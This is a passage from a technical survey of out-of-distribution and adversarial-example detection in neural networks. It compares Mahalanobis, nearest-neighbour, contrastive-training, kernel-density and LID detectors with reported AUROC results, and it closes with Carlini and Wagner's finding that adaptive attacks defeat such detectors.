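| Image classifier trained from scratch | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.749 | 0.810 |
| DNA classifier trained from scratch | 10 classes of bacteria, 60 new ones | 0.531 | 0.690 |
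| Vision transformer, pretrained only | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.672 | 0.799 |
| The same, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.944 | 0.931 |
| BERT language model, pretrained only | Known and unknown user requests | 0.755 | 0.920 |
| The same, fine-tuned on the requests | Known and unknown user requests | 0.979 | 0.976 |

Fine-tuning continues a pretrained network's training on the task at hand. Ren and colleagues conjecture that this leaves few features that the classes share, so the background has little to cancel. Janiak and colleagues later found a similar pattern on ImageNet, where the correction helped most on models that had not been fine-tuned on that dataset. But on the bacteria, the correction still improved a fine-tuned model from 0.559 to 0.720.

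The relative distance was also more stable during training. Between steps 50,000 and 500,000, the DNA classifier's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, while the plain distance's AUROC fell from 0.662 to 0.531. The relative distance's AUROC rose along with the accuracy.

The method's weakness follows from the same algebra. In the simulation, an input could be at 1 in the first dimension, like a normal input, but at 5 in the second. It would then be 20 standard deviations from anything in the training data, which adds 400 to the plain distance but almost nothing to the relative distance. The correction should therefore also cancel much of the signal that Kamoi and Kobayashi found in the narrow directions.

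Müller and Hein's results for ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier, are consistent with this. At the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, the relative distance lowered the share of OOD images accepted from 69.9% to 58.2% on NINCO, a hard near-OOD collection. But it raised the average share across five collections, including NINCO, from 49.5% to 62.5%.

### Nearest neighbours

The Gaussian score can also fail when a class isn't shaped like a Gaussian. Suppose a class consists of two tight clumps, at −3 and 3 along some direction. Its mean is 0, so an input at 0 scores as normal, although the closest training example is about 3 away.

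Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, measure the distance to the training examples themselves. They first divide each representation by its length:

z = f(x) / ‖f(x)‖

The anomaly score r_k(z) is the Euclidean distance from z to its k-th nearest training vector. The experiments used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet, and averaging the distances to the k nearest vectors worked about equally well. The method needs no class labels beyond any used to train the network.

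The k-th distance is also a rough estimate of density. If the k nearest of n training vectors fit within a radius r_k, the density there is roughly

p(z) ≈ k / (n · b · r_k^(m−1))

where m is the number of features and b is a constant. The exponent is m − 1 because vectors of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere. From this, Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on r_k is equivalent to a threshold on the estimated probability that an input is normal. The proof assumes that OOD inputs are spread evenly over the regions where normal data are rare, which real OOD collections need not be.

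They also tested whether the representations of each class were normally distributed, and the test rejected normality. This is limited evidence, since with a large sample such a test rejects normality even when the departure from a Gaussian is slight. The detection results matter more, and they were mixed. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours accepted 29.2% of OOD images on average and the Mahalanobis distance 37.9%. But the Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five collections, including house numbers, where it accepted 9.2% of the images and nearest neighbours accepted 28.0%.

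On ImageNet, nearest neighbours accepted an average of 54.7% of out-of-distribution images, compared with 87.4% for the Mahalanobis distance. Nearest neighbours accepted only 10.9% of texture images but 78.2% of photographs of places, which was worse than softmax confidence at 74.0%.

The main drawback is storage. The representations of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, at 2,048 numbers each, take up about 10 gigabytes, while the class means and covariance matrix of the Gaussian score need about 25 megabytes. A random 1% of the training images worked just as well in this test, accepting 54.3% of OOD images. The search took about 3 milliseconds per image with the full set and no measurable time with the sample.

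Dividing by length was essential in an ImageNet network trained with a contrastive method. Without it, the share of OOD images accepted as normal rose by 61 percentage points. Normal images had longer vectors than OOD images in that network, so two normal vectors could be far apart even if they pointed in similar directions. After the division, every vector has length 1, so the squared distance between two vectors is 2 − 2 cos θ, which depends only on the angle θ between them.

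Sun and colleagues' main comparison therefore changed two things at once, because their nearest-neighbour score used normalised vectors and the Mahalanobis baseline did not.

### Normalising the features

Müller and Hein's method, Mahalanobis++, applies the same division to the Gaussian score. It divides each training representation by its length before estimating the class means and shared covariance, and divides each new input's representation by its length before scoring it. The method needs no new data and almost no extra computation.

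It helps because lengths can differ greatly between classes, which makes a shared covariance misleading. Suppose that along one direction class A has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, while class B has mean 20 and standard deviation 5. If the classes are equally common, their shared variance is (0.25 + 25)/2, or about 12.6. An input at 0 is four class A standard deviations from class A's mean, a squared distance of 16. With the shared variance, the squared distance is 0.32, so the input looks normal.

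Müller and Hein saw this in SwinV2-B, the accurate ImageNet classifier on which the plain score did badly. Images with short vectors got low anomaly scores whether they were normal or not. Plain black or single-coloured images often produce short vectors, which helps to explain why the detector missed some very easy cases. It failed 10 of 17 tests on simple synthetic images before normalisation and none afterwards, where failing a test meant accepting at least 10% of its images.

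Normalisation also made the data fit the Gaussian model better. The mean squared relative difference between class variances and the shared variance fell from 0.26 to 0.12, and the vectors had fewer extreme values. The share of NINCO images accepted by mistake fell from 58.2% to 31.3%.

The table gives the average share of OOD images accepted by mistake across 44 ImageNet models:

| Anomaly score | Five OOD collections | NINCO alone |
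|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 52.7% | 58.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% | 61.5% |
| Plain Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 49.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised | 38.9% | 43.2% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 42.9% |

Mahalanobis++ beat nearest neighbours on all 44 models when results were averaged over the five collections. Both methods use normalised vectors, so the Gaussian assumption was not the main obstacle in these models. Mahalanobis++ probably did better because it accounts for how much the vectors spread in each direction, while nearest-neighbour scoring treats all directions alike.

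Normalisation improved the plain distance on 41 of the 44 models. Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers whose training, with a mix of augmentation and regularisation, already gives vectors of regular length. The share of out-of-distribution inputs accepted rose from 25.7% to 28.3% on one of these transformers, and from 49.5% to 52.0% on the third exception, ResNet50. Normalisation also prevents the detector from catching an input whose vector has a normal direction but an abnormal length.

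Janiak and colleagues make the correction adjustable by dividing each vector by its length raised to a power β. Setting β = 0 leaves the vector unchanged, and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. The best value varies by model and dataset. They choose β without OOD examples, based on how many directions the normal data vary in locally and how quickly the variance within classes falls from the widest direction to the narrowest. The chosen value usually beat both fixed settings.

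*MahaVar* keeps β = 1 and adds the variance of an input's distances to all the classes. A normal image tends to be close to one class and far from the rest, with squared distances such as 5, 95, 100 and 105. An OOD image might have 60, 90, 100 and 110, which vary much less. The method improved on earlier Mahalanobis scores on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Its theory assumes that the class means are all equally far apart, which is impossible for ImageNet's 1,000 classes in a network with only 768 features. The variance does differ less between normal and OOD images in such networks.

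### Global and local scores on frozen networks

All the Gaussian corrections above use class labels, which are often missing when someone deploys a large pretrained model as is. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compares two detectors that need only unlabelled normal data. One is the label-free Mahalanobis distance, a global method that describes all the data with one mean and one covariance matrix. It adds a small constant to the variances so that the matrix can be inverted.

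The other, ReSCOPED, looks at the density around each input. It trains a small diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, on the frozen network's representations. From this it estimates s(z), the gradient of the log-density, which statisticians call the score. It also estimates the curvature κ(z), which is minus the sum of the log-density's second derivatives, one for each feature. The detector combines them in a ratio:

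T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z)

For a standard Gaussian with d features, s(z) = −z and κ(z) = d, so T(z) = ‖z‖²/d. With 512 features, nearly all normal inputs have T close to 1. An input at the mean has T = 0, and ReSCOPED would flag it because normal inputs almost never lie there. The Mahalanobis distance would rank the same input as the most normal possible. For real data the usual value of T may not be 1, so ReSCOPED learns the distribution of T on normal examples and flags inputs whose T is rare in that distribution.

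The diffusion model has about 8 million parameters and takes two minutes to train on one GPU. Scoring an input adds about 5.4 milliseconds for a language model with 2,560 features. The Mahalanobis distance doesn't need an extra network.

Barkley and colleagues ran both detectors on DINOv3, a family of vision models, and Qwen3, a family of language models. These are the AUROCs, with near-OOD images in the first three rows and text from other sources in the last three:

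| Frozen network | Normal data | Global Mahalanobis | ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.707 | 0.614 |
| DINOv3, base | ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.797 | 0.834 |
| DINOv3, large | ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.887 | 0.882 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | Film reviews | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Film reviews | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Film reviews | 0.951 | 0.949 |

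The gap almost disappears in the largest model of each family, and Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as representations improve. The representation makes a large difference. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and CIFAR-100 as OOD, the label-free distance had an AUROC of 0.838 in Ren and colleagues' experiments and 0.970 on the large DINOv3 model.

But larger models did not always help. On the film reviews, the Mahalanobis distance did slightly better with BERT, a much older language model, than with any of the Qwen3 models. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and house numbers as OOD, the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC fell from 0.997 on the small DINOv3 model to 0.983 on the large one. The comparison covers only two detectors, and the choice of detector can still matter a great deal in other strong networks. On SwinV2-L, which classifies 87.5% of ImageNet images correctly,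 Müller and Hein reduced the share of accepted OOD images from 41.8% to 24.7% by normalisation alone.

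## Contrastive training for detection

If a network maps an unfamiliar input and a normal one to the same vector, both get the same value from every distance score described so far. Researchers have therefore tried to train networks so that fewer unfamiliar inputs have vectors close to those of normal inputs.

### What classifier training can discard

*Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Winkens, Bunel and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with inputs that consist of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Suppose x₁ is near −1 for one class and near 1 for the other, while x₂ is near 0 for both. The network can classify every training example from x₁ alone, so training doesn't require its representation to include x₂. If the representation is f = x₁, an abnormal input at (1, 50) gets the same representation as a normal one at (1, 0).

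Training doesn't force the network to drop x₂ either. Kamoi and Kobayashi detected house numbers in narrow directions that had survived ordinary classifier training. Winkens and colleagues suspect that features useful for near-OOD detection survive mostly by chance. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier five times and ranked each CIFAR-100 image among normal images. Across runs, an image's percentile rank had an average standard deviation of 20.7 points, which their own training method reduced to 10.6.

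### The contrastive loss

In contrastive training, the network has to tell each image apart from all the others, including images of the same class. Most of the detectors in this section build on SimCLR, a method from 2020 that needs no labels. It makes two altered copies of each image in a batch, using random crops, flips and colour changes. Two copies of the same image form a positive pair, and copies of different images form negative pairs.

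Each copy passes through the network f and then through a small extra network called the projection head. Dividing the head's output by its length gives a vector u of length 1. If copy i has copy j as its partner, its loss is

ℓ_i = −log [ exp(u_i · u_j / τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(u_i · u_k / τ) ]

The sum covers the other 2N − 1 copies in the batch, and training minimises the average loss over all 2N copies. The product u_i · u_k is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The temperature τ is a positive constant. The formula is an ordinary softmax loss for picking out the copy's partner.

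A batch of two images has four copies, so each copy (the "anchor") has one positive and two negatives. Suppose the anchor's similarity is 0.8 to the positive, and 0.4 and 0 to the negatives. With τ = 0.5, the exponentials are e^1.6 = 4.95, e^0.8 = 2.23 and e^0 = 1, so

ℓ = −log [ 4.95 / (4.95 + 2.23 + 1) ] ≈ 0.50

If training lowers the closer negative's similarity to the anchor from 0.4 to 0, the loss falls to 0.34. That negative may belong to the anchor's own class, and then the network can only separate the two by using something other than class. In the two-number example, x₂ would now help to tell members of a class apart.

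But the loss also trains the network to ignore whatever differs between two copies of an image, such as a colour tint. This effect is strongest in the projection head, so many detectors use the representation f(x) from just before it.

Detection also depends on the temperature τ. At τ = 0.1, the loss in the example is already 0.02, so further training can reduce it only slightly. *SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) used CIFAR-10 as normal data and CIFAR-100 as OOD, and its AUROC fell from 0.895 at τ = 0.5 to 0.855 at 0.1 and 0.667 at 0.001.

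### Rotated copies as negatives

SimCLR normally leaves out rotation, because treating a rotated copy as a positive can make the representation worse for classification. *CSI* (short for "contrasting shifted instances"; Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) uses rotated copies as negatives. It rotates each image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and treats the results as four different images. Training then pulls the representation of an upright horse towards those of other crops of the same upright picture and pushes it away from that of the sideways horse. The sideways horse is a substitute for an OOD input, so the method needs no real OOD data. A small additional classifier learns to predict the rotation, and training minimises the sum of the contrastive and classification losses.

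Tack and colleagues also proposed a score that works with any contrastive network:

s(x) = max_m cos(z(x_m), z(x)) · ‖z(x)‖

Here z is the projection head's output before the division by length, and x_m runs over the training images. A high score indicates a normal image. For example, an image with a similarity of 0.95 to its closest training image and a vector length of 20 scores 19, while one with a similarity of 0.8 and a length of 12 scores 9.6. Length helps because contrastive training tends to give normal images longer vectors. Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour score discards length.

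The full CSI score sums s(x) over the four rotations, comparing each rotated image with training images rotated the same way. It also includes the rotation classifier's output and averages over random crops and colour changes.

In one set of tests, each class in turn was treated as normal and all the others as abnormal. CSI's mean AUROC was 0.943 on CIFAR-10, against 0.901 for the best earlier method, and 0.896 against 0.798 on CIFAR-100's 20 broad categories. With all of CIFAR-10 as normal data and no labels, CSI had an AUROC of 0.998 on images of house numbers and 0.892 on CIFAR-100. Its AUROC was 0.975 on a popular resized version of LSUN, but Tack and colleagues found that faulty resizing had left artefacts that made those images easy to detect. On a correctly resized version, the AUROC was 0.903.

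The choice of transformation has a large effect. Plain SimCLR had a mean AUROC of 0.879 on the one-class CIFAR-10 tests, and Tack and colleagues added one transformation at a time, either as a positive or as a negative:

| Added transformation | AUROC as a positive | AUROC as a negative | How well plain SimCLR detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.765 | 0.943 | 0.852 |
| Shuffling parts of the image | 0.731 | 0.907 | 0.838 |
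| Blanking out a patch | 0.843 | 0.885 | 0.795 |
| Blur | 0.880 | 0.892 | 0.760 |
| Noise | 0.855 | 0.893 | 0.744 |
| Edge filter | 0.850 | 0.883 | 0.692 |

The last column gives plain SimCLR's AUROC for separating transformed images from untransformed ones. Computing it requires only normal data, so an engineer can use it to choose a transformation. The two best transformations, rotation and shuffling, have the highest AUROCs, but the AUROC doesn't rank the others well.

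Rotated images are bad negatives for some data. A picture of fabric still looks normal when turned sideways, and when Tack and colleagues used textures as normal data, rotated negatives made detection worse than plain SimCLR, while noisy negatives made it better. The choice of positives also matters, since removing random crops from SimCLR lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.879 to 0.557.

Further ablations on CIFAR-10 suggest that CSI's training and its score both contribute. Contrasting rotated copies without predicting the rotation gave an AUROC of 0.916, predicting the rotation without contrasting gave 0.886, and doing both gave 0.943. When Tack and colleagues scored the fully trained network with only the simple formula above, the AUROC was 0.913. The gains did not come from a generally better representation, since a linear classifier trained on CSI's representations was 90.2% accurate,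 compared with 90.5% for plain SimCLR.

### Gaussian scores on contrastive features

Sehwag and colleagues used a simpler score in their detector, SSD. They trained a network with SimCLR and applied the label-free Mahalanobis distance to its normalised representations. At the last layer, fitting a single Gaussian to all the data worked better than splitting the data into clusters.

In the main comparison, SSD had a higher AUROC than the baseline on 15 of the 23 pairs of datasets and tied on three. The baseline was the Mahalanobis distance on an ordinary classifier with the same training budget. With CIFAR-100 as normal data and CIFAR-10 as OOD, SSD's AUROC was 0.696 and the baseline's was 0.553. With the datasets swapped, both had 0.906.

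SSD failed on ImageNet-O, a collection designed to be hard to tell from ImageNet. Its AUROC was 0.452, worse than guessing, while the ordinary classifier had 0.755. Sehwag and colleagues then gave the detector five examples from each class of the OOD data. They fitted a second Gaussian to these examples and subtracted the distance to it:

S(x) = D²_normal − D²_OOD

This has the same form as the relative Mahalanobis distance, with abnormal examples in place of the background. The AUROC on ImageNet-O rose to 0.933. The contrastive representation must therefore have already contained the necessary information, but the single Gaussian did not capture it.

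### Adding class labels

Winkens and colleagues trained a large network with the SimCLR contrastive loss alone for 1,000 passes through the data, then with both that loss and a classification loss for another 100 or 200. Their detector fits a Gaussian to each class, using only the representation just before the logits.

They also used label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class slightly below 1. Without it, the network can keep lowering its loss by driving the correct logit towards infinity, which spreads out the representations. With it, each class forms a tighter cluster, which should suit a Gaussian score. The ablation shows how much the two changes contributed to the AUROC:

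| Training | CIFAR-100 normal, CIFAR-10 OOD | CIFAR-10 normal, CIFAR-100 OOD | CIFAR-10 normal, house numbers OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.639 | 0.811 | 0.967 |
| Label smoothing or contrastive training alone | 0.721 to 0.741 | 0.908 to 0.909 | 0.988 to 0.992 |
| Both | 0.783 | 0.929 | 0.995 |

Label smoothing changes the classifier's loss only slightly, but by itself it helped about as much as contrastive training did. It accounts for more than half of the total gain in the first column and over 80% in the second. The best result in the first column is only slightly above the 0.771 that Winkens and colleagues list for plain softmax confidence.

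Contrastive training helped most with the OOD images nearest to the normal data. To measure nearness, Winkens and colleagues trained five classifiers on the normal and OOD classes together, then took the logarithm of the average probability that these classifiers gave to the normal classes when shown OOD images. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, this score ranged from −7.4 to −0.8 across CIFAR-100's classes, which corresponds to probabilities of about 0.06% to 45%. Contrastive training raised the AUROC by 0.18 for images scoring above −5. But the network still confused buses and pickup trucks, which were not in its training data, with the cars and trucks that were.

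Supervised contrastive training uses labels in the contrastive loss. All images in the batch with the anchor's label become positives, so training pulls the representations of each class together. When Sehwag and colleagues added labels to SSD in this way, the AUROC rose from 0.906 to 0.934 with CIFAR-10 as normal data and CIFAR-100 as OOD. With the datasets swapped, it rose from 0.696 to 0.721. They got 0.783 on that second pair by training a small classifier on the representations and using its softmax confidence, compared with 0.780 for the softmax confidence of an ordinary classifier.

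These gains are hard to reconcile with the idea that contrastive training helps by preserving differences within a class. Pulling all members of a class together encourages the network to discard those differences, as classifier training does, yet detection improved. Tighter clusters could be part of the reason, as with label smoothing.

### Clusters in the embedding space

Sinhamahapatra, Koner and colleagues (2022), in *Is it all a cluster game?*, examined whether better clusters lead to better detection. They measured how well each class separates from its nearest neighbour among the other classes:

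separation = (between − within) / max(between, within)

Here "within" is a typical distance between members of the class, and "between" is a typical distance from those members to the nearest other class. If these are 2 and 5, the separation is 0.6. A negative value means the classes overlap.

On CIFAR-10, supervised contrastive training separated the classes well, and ordinary classifier training did nearly as well. SimCLR's classes mostly overlapped, which makes sense because its loss pushes members of the same class apart. Yet SimCLR, with a single Gaussian fitted to all the data, detected CIFAR-100 images very well, so good detection evidently doesn't require well-separated classes.

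Sinhamahapatra and colleagues scored inputs by cosine similarity to the class means and found that an ordinary classifier beat both contrastive methods with CIFAR-100 as normal data. In the same setting, Sehwag and colleagues' ordinary classifier had an AUROC of only 0.553 with the Mahalanobis distance. Some of the apparent benefit of contrastive training may therefore come from pairing ordinary classifiers with a score that doesn't suit them.

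Giving each cluster its own threshold usually worked slightly worse than using one threshold for all, even though the widest cluster had almost 2.5 times the radius of the narrowest. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues concluded that there was "no clear winner", because the best combination of training and score changed with the network and the data.

### Unfamiliar and adversarial images together

The detectors above were designed for unfamiliar images, and CSI's use of vector length could make it worse at detecting adversarial ones. Guille-Escuret, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) point out in *CADet* that adversarial changes typically make the representation longer, which would make the image look more normal to CSI. Their detector, also called CADet, leaves out length and aims to detect both unfamiliar and adversarial images.

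CADet makes 50 random copies of the test image by cropping and flipping it. It computes m_in, the average similarity between these copies, and m_out, their average similarity to copies of 300 normal images. The score is

m_in + γ · m_out

where a high value means normal. The constant γ gives the two terms equal variance on a separate set of 2,000 normal images, so the method needs no abnormal examples. Both terms should be lower for abnormal images. An unfamiliar image should be less similar to the normal ones, and a network trained to match copies of normal images should be worse at matching copies of an abnormal one.

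Guille-Escuret and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on ImageNet with a later version of SimCLR. They tested it on two OOD collections, ImageNet-O and plant photographs from iNaturalist. They also tested it on three adversarial attacks: the one-step attack, PGD (which takes many small steps) and CW (which searches for a very small change that works). The table gives the AUROCs, with the best competing detector for each test in the last column:

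| Abnormal images | CADet, contrastive network | CADet, ordinary classifier | Best competing detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 0.834 | 0.953 | 0.905 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.823 | 0.707 | 0.812 |
| PGD attack | 0.949 | 0.753 | 0.948 |
| CW attack | 0.959 | 0.710 | 0.952 |
| One-step attack | 0.976 | 0.835 | 0.960 |

The competitors in the last three rows had all been tuned on adversarial images. The only one tested without such tuning reached at most 0.757. For unfamiliar images, contrastive training helped on ImageNet-O, but the ordinary classifier was much better on the plant photographs. Guille-Escuret and colleagues suspect that contrastive networks rely heavily on backgrounds, which are similar in the plant photographs and in ImageNet.

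The two similarities detect different kinds of input, so a score that used only one would miss much of what the other detects. The PGD attack lowered the average m_in by about two standard deviations of its normal variation but m_out by only 0.4. For ImageNet-O, m_in fell by 0.3 standard deviations and m_out by 1.1.

The ImageNet-O result is also far above SSD's 0.452, although both detectors use a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with a form of SimCLR. The training details differ, but the gap again suggests that the choice of score matters a lot with contrastive features.

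CADet passes many copies of each image through the network, though fewer may work nearly as well. Guille-Escuret and colleagues consider its performance with a ResNet50 too poor for real-world use. The attacks in their tests targeted a separate classifier and were not designed to evade CADet.

### Large pretrained networks

Most of these methods train a new network on the normal data, which takes a lot of compute and may no longer be worthwhile. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares six families of pretrained vision models without further training. With nearest-neighbour scoring, DINOv2 beat the others by a large margin and performed about as well as more complex methods. Fine-tuning on the normal data did not reliably improve detection, particularly when the normal data covered many kinds of object.

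Results on CIFAR-10 are similar. With CIFAR-100 as OOD, the AUROC was 0.892 for CSI, 0.929 for Winkens and colleagues' method and 0.934 for SSD with labels. Barkley and colleagues got a higher AUROC, 0.970, from the large DINOv3 model with the label-free distance. The comparison isn't equal, because DINOv3 is much larger and its pretraining images probably included many of the things shown in CIFAR-100. These differences are an advantage for someone who just wants to flag images unlike a given reference set.

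The strength of these models could come from their data or from how they were trained. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) studied this for CLIP in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. CLIP was trained with a contrastive loss to match 400 million images with their captions, and it loses less accuracy than earlier classifiers when the style or source of the images changes. When Fang and colleagues trained a CLIP model and an ordinary classifier on the same 464,000 ImageNet pictures, the CLIP model was no more robust. Several contrastive methods trained only on ImageNet images also gave little or no extra robustness. The main cause of CLIP's robustness was its more diverse training data. These experiments measured accuracy on changed images, not detection, but they give a reason to doubt that the contrastive loss explains everything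 a large contrastive model does well.

The training objective still seems to make some difference. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) compares pretrained networks as the basis for detecting defects in photographs of manufactured goods. Nearly all gave an AUROC above 0.98 for whole images. The best had been trained both contrastively and to fill in hidden parts of images, as DINOv2 was, while a network trained only to fill in hidden parts did worst. Detection performance also correlated strongly (R² = 0.91) with how accurately a linear classifier could label ImageNet images from each network's representations. CSI had improved detection without improving this kind of accuracy, but large pretrained networks differ from each other much more than CSI differs from SimCLR.

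## Detecting adversarial examples

Attacks on a classifier aim to change its output, and most don't constrain its hidden layers. An altered image can therefore get a confident wrong label even though its representation is unlike that of any normal image. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD, the many-step attack, and set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of normal images. Softmax confidence flagged none of the altered images, while the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98%. The same distance flagged only 70% of images of house numbers, so the almost imperceptibly altered images were easier to detect than images of an unrelated subject.

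### Why alterations leave traces

Photographs fill only a thin region of the space of possible pixel values, since nearly every random combination of pixels looks like static. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) start from the idea that moving within this region changes what a picture shows. If so, an alteration that changes the label the network assigns but not the picture's content should push the image out of the region.

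To check this, they followed a few handwritten digits through a many-step attack. At each step they estimated how densely training examples from the digit's true class surrounded its representation, and did the same for the wrong class that the network ended up choosing. The density for the true class fell while the density for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step where the network's label changed.

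Distance reveals the trace when the altered image is still far from the wrong class. It helps much less when the image ends up close to that class, either near the boundary between the two classes or well past it.

### Kernel density

Feinman and colleagues measured density in the last hidden layer. If the classifier assigns an input x to class t, the density is a sum over the training examples x_i of that class:

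K(x) = Σ_{i in t} exp(−‖f(x) − f(x_i)‖² / σ²)

Each training example adds nearly 1 to the density if its representation is very close to that of x, and almost nothing if it is far away. The bandwidth σ sets what counts as close. Suppose σ = 1 and the class has three training examples. An input at distances 1, 1 and 2 from them has a density of 0.75, while one at distances 2, 2 and 3 has a density of 0.04. An input with a low density for its predicted class may be adversarial.

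Unlike the Gaussian score, this method assumes no particular shape for the class, but it does require a good bandwidth, σ. If σ is too small, ordinary gaps between training examples look abnormal, and if it is too large, the estimate smooths over real gaps.

Feinman and colleagues added a second measurement for images that end up near a class boundary. They ran the classifier 50 times, switching off a random selection of its units each time, and used the variation in its outputs as a measure of uncertainty. Density and uncertainty each worked better on a different kind of attack. When the attack on CIFAR-10 images stopped as soon as the label changed, uncertainty rose for 83.4% of images and density fell for 76.4%. When the attack continued well past that point, density fell for 98.8% of images, but uncertainty rose for only 4.0% because the classifier had become very sure of the wrong label.

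A logistic regression combined the two. Its AUROC over five kinds of attack was 0.926 on handwritten digits and 0.855 on CIFAR-10. The normal group in these tests included images with random noise of about the same size as the adversarial alterations, so a detector that reacted only to noise would have done badly.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Two points can have the same density around them but different local geometry. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a normal point and an adversarial one. Both have 50 neighbours within the same distance, the same average distance to their neighbours and the same kernel density, but the number of neighbours grows differently with distance around each point.

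In a space of m dimensions, the volume of a ball of radius r is proportional to r^m. Doubling the radius doubles the volume in one dimension and multiplies it by 1,024 in ten. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) uses this growth to estimate a dimension from data. Let F(r) be the probability that a random normal example lies within distance r of x. Then

LID(r) = r · F′(r) / F(r)

and the LID at x is the limit as r shrinks to zero. If F(r) = c · r^m for some constant c, the formula gives r · c · m · r^(m−1) / (c · r^m) = m, as it should.

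With a finite sample, Ma and colleagues estimate the LID from the distances r_1 to r_k between x and its k nearest neighbours:

LID(x) ≈ −[ (1/k) Σ_i log(r_i / r_k) ]⁻¹

Suppose the four nearest neighbours of one input are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. Dividing each distance by the largest and taking logarithms gives an average of −0.59, so the LID estimate is 1.7. For another input with neighbours at 3, 3.4, 3.7 and 4, the average is −0.13 and the estimate is 7.6. The fourth neighbour is at distance 4 in both cases, so a score based on that distance alone would be the same for both inputs. In the illustration with equal densities, the LID was 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

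Altered inputs should have a higher LID because an attack can change every pixel independently. Normal images vary in relatively few ways, and an attack can move an image away from them in any of the remaining directions. The altered image's neighbours are also likely to come from several groups of normal images, which together span more dimensions than any one group. This argument is plausible but not a proof, and Ma and colleagues rely on experiments to support it.

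Their detector estimates the LID at every layer of the network by comparing each input with about 100 normal examples. It passes the estimates to a logistic regression, which learns to separate altered images from normal and randomly noisy ones. For CIFAR-10 images altered with the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, the AUROC was 0.989, compared with 0.938 for a detector combining density and uncertainty. Most of the signal came from the last layers. On the simpler one-step attack, the AUROC was only 0.824.

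### Mahalanobis distances from every layer

Lee and colleagues' 2018 paper also covered adversarial images. They used their full method, with both pre-processing and combined layers. To set the layer weights, they trained the logistic regression on 10% of the test images, and they evaluated the detector on the rest. Lee and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a regression trained only on the one-step attack, to see how well it would detect attacks it had not met. These are the AUROCs for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10:

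| Attack | LID, trained on the same attack | Mahalanobis, trained on the same attack | LID, trained on the one-step attack | Mahalanobis, trained on the one-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Many-step | 0.963 | 0.996 | 0.954 | 0.989 |
| DeepFool | 0.885 | 0.916 | 0.719 | 0.781 |
| CW | 0.822 | 0.958 | 0.775 | 0.939 |

The 95.8% is an AUROC according to the results table, although the paper's introduction describes it as a detection rate. With matching training data, the Mahalanobis detector had a higher AUROC than LID in 23 of 24 combinations of network, dataset and attack.

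DeepFool, like CW, looks for a small change that alters the label. But training on the one-step attack lowered the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by only 0.02 on CW and by more than 0.13 on DeepFool, so good performance on one unseen attack doesn't reliably predict performance on another. Kernel density combined with softmax confidence did far worse on the many-step attack, where its AUROC was 0.823 with matching training data and 0.162 after training on the one-step attack. The pattern the regression had learned was reversed for the new attack, so it usually ranked altered images as more normal than real ones.

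A later comparison on medical images also favors the Mahalanobis distance over LID, but it is less reliable. Uwimana and Senanayake (2021), in *Out of Distribution Detection and Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, tested both detectors on microscope images of blood cells, some with malaria parasites. They report AUROCs on CW of 0.994 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.896 for LID. However, all eight of their AUROCs are identical to every decimal place for two different networks, which suggests a copying error.

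### Attackers who know about the detector

The comparisons above all used fixed attacks, which were designed to fool the classifier without regard to the detector. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) distinguishes three kinds of attacker. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know there is a detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but has no access to the trained detector or its exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the trained detector itself. (*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) instead uses "limited knowledge" to mean that the attacker is unaware of the detector.) An adaptive attack is designed to get past a particular defence.

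Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, and adaptive attacks defeated all of them. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Six were much less effective than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know the detector was there. On the more complex images, people could not see the alterations that evaded detection.

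These results weaken the argument that an altered image must leave the region of normal data. Many attacks move images out of that region, but mostly because the attacks aren't constrained to keep them inside it. Carlini and Wagner concluded that adversarial examples need not have the properties previously thought intrinsic to them.

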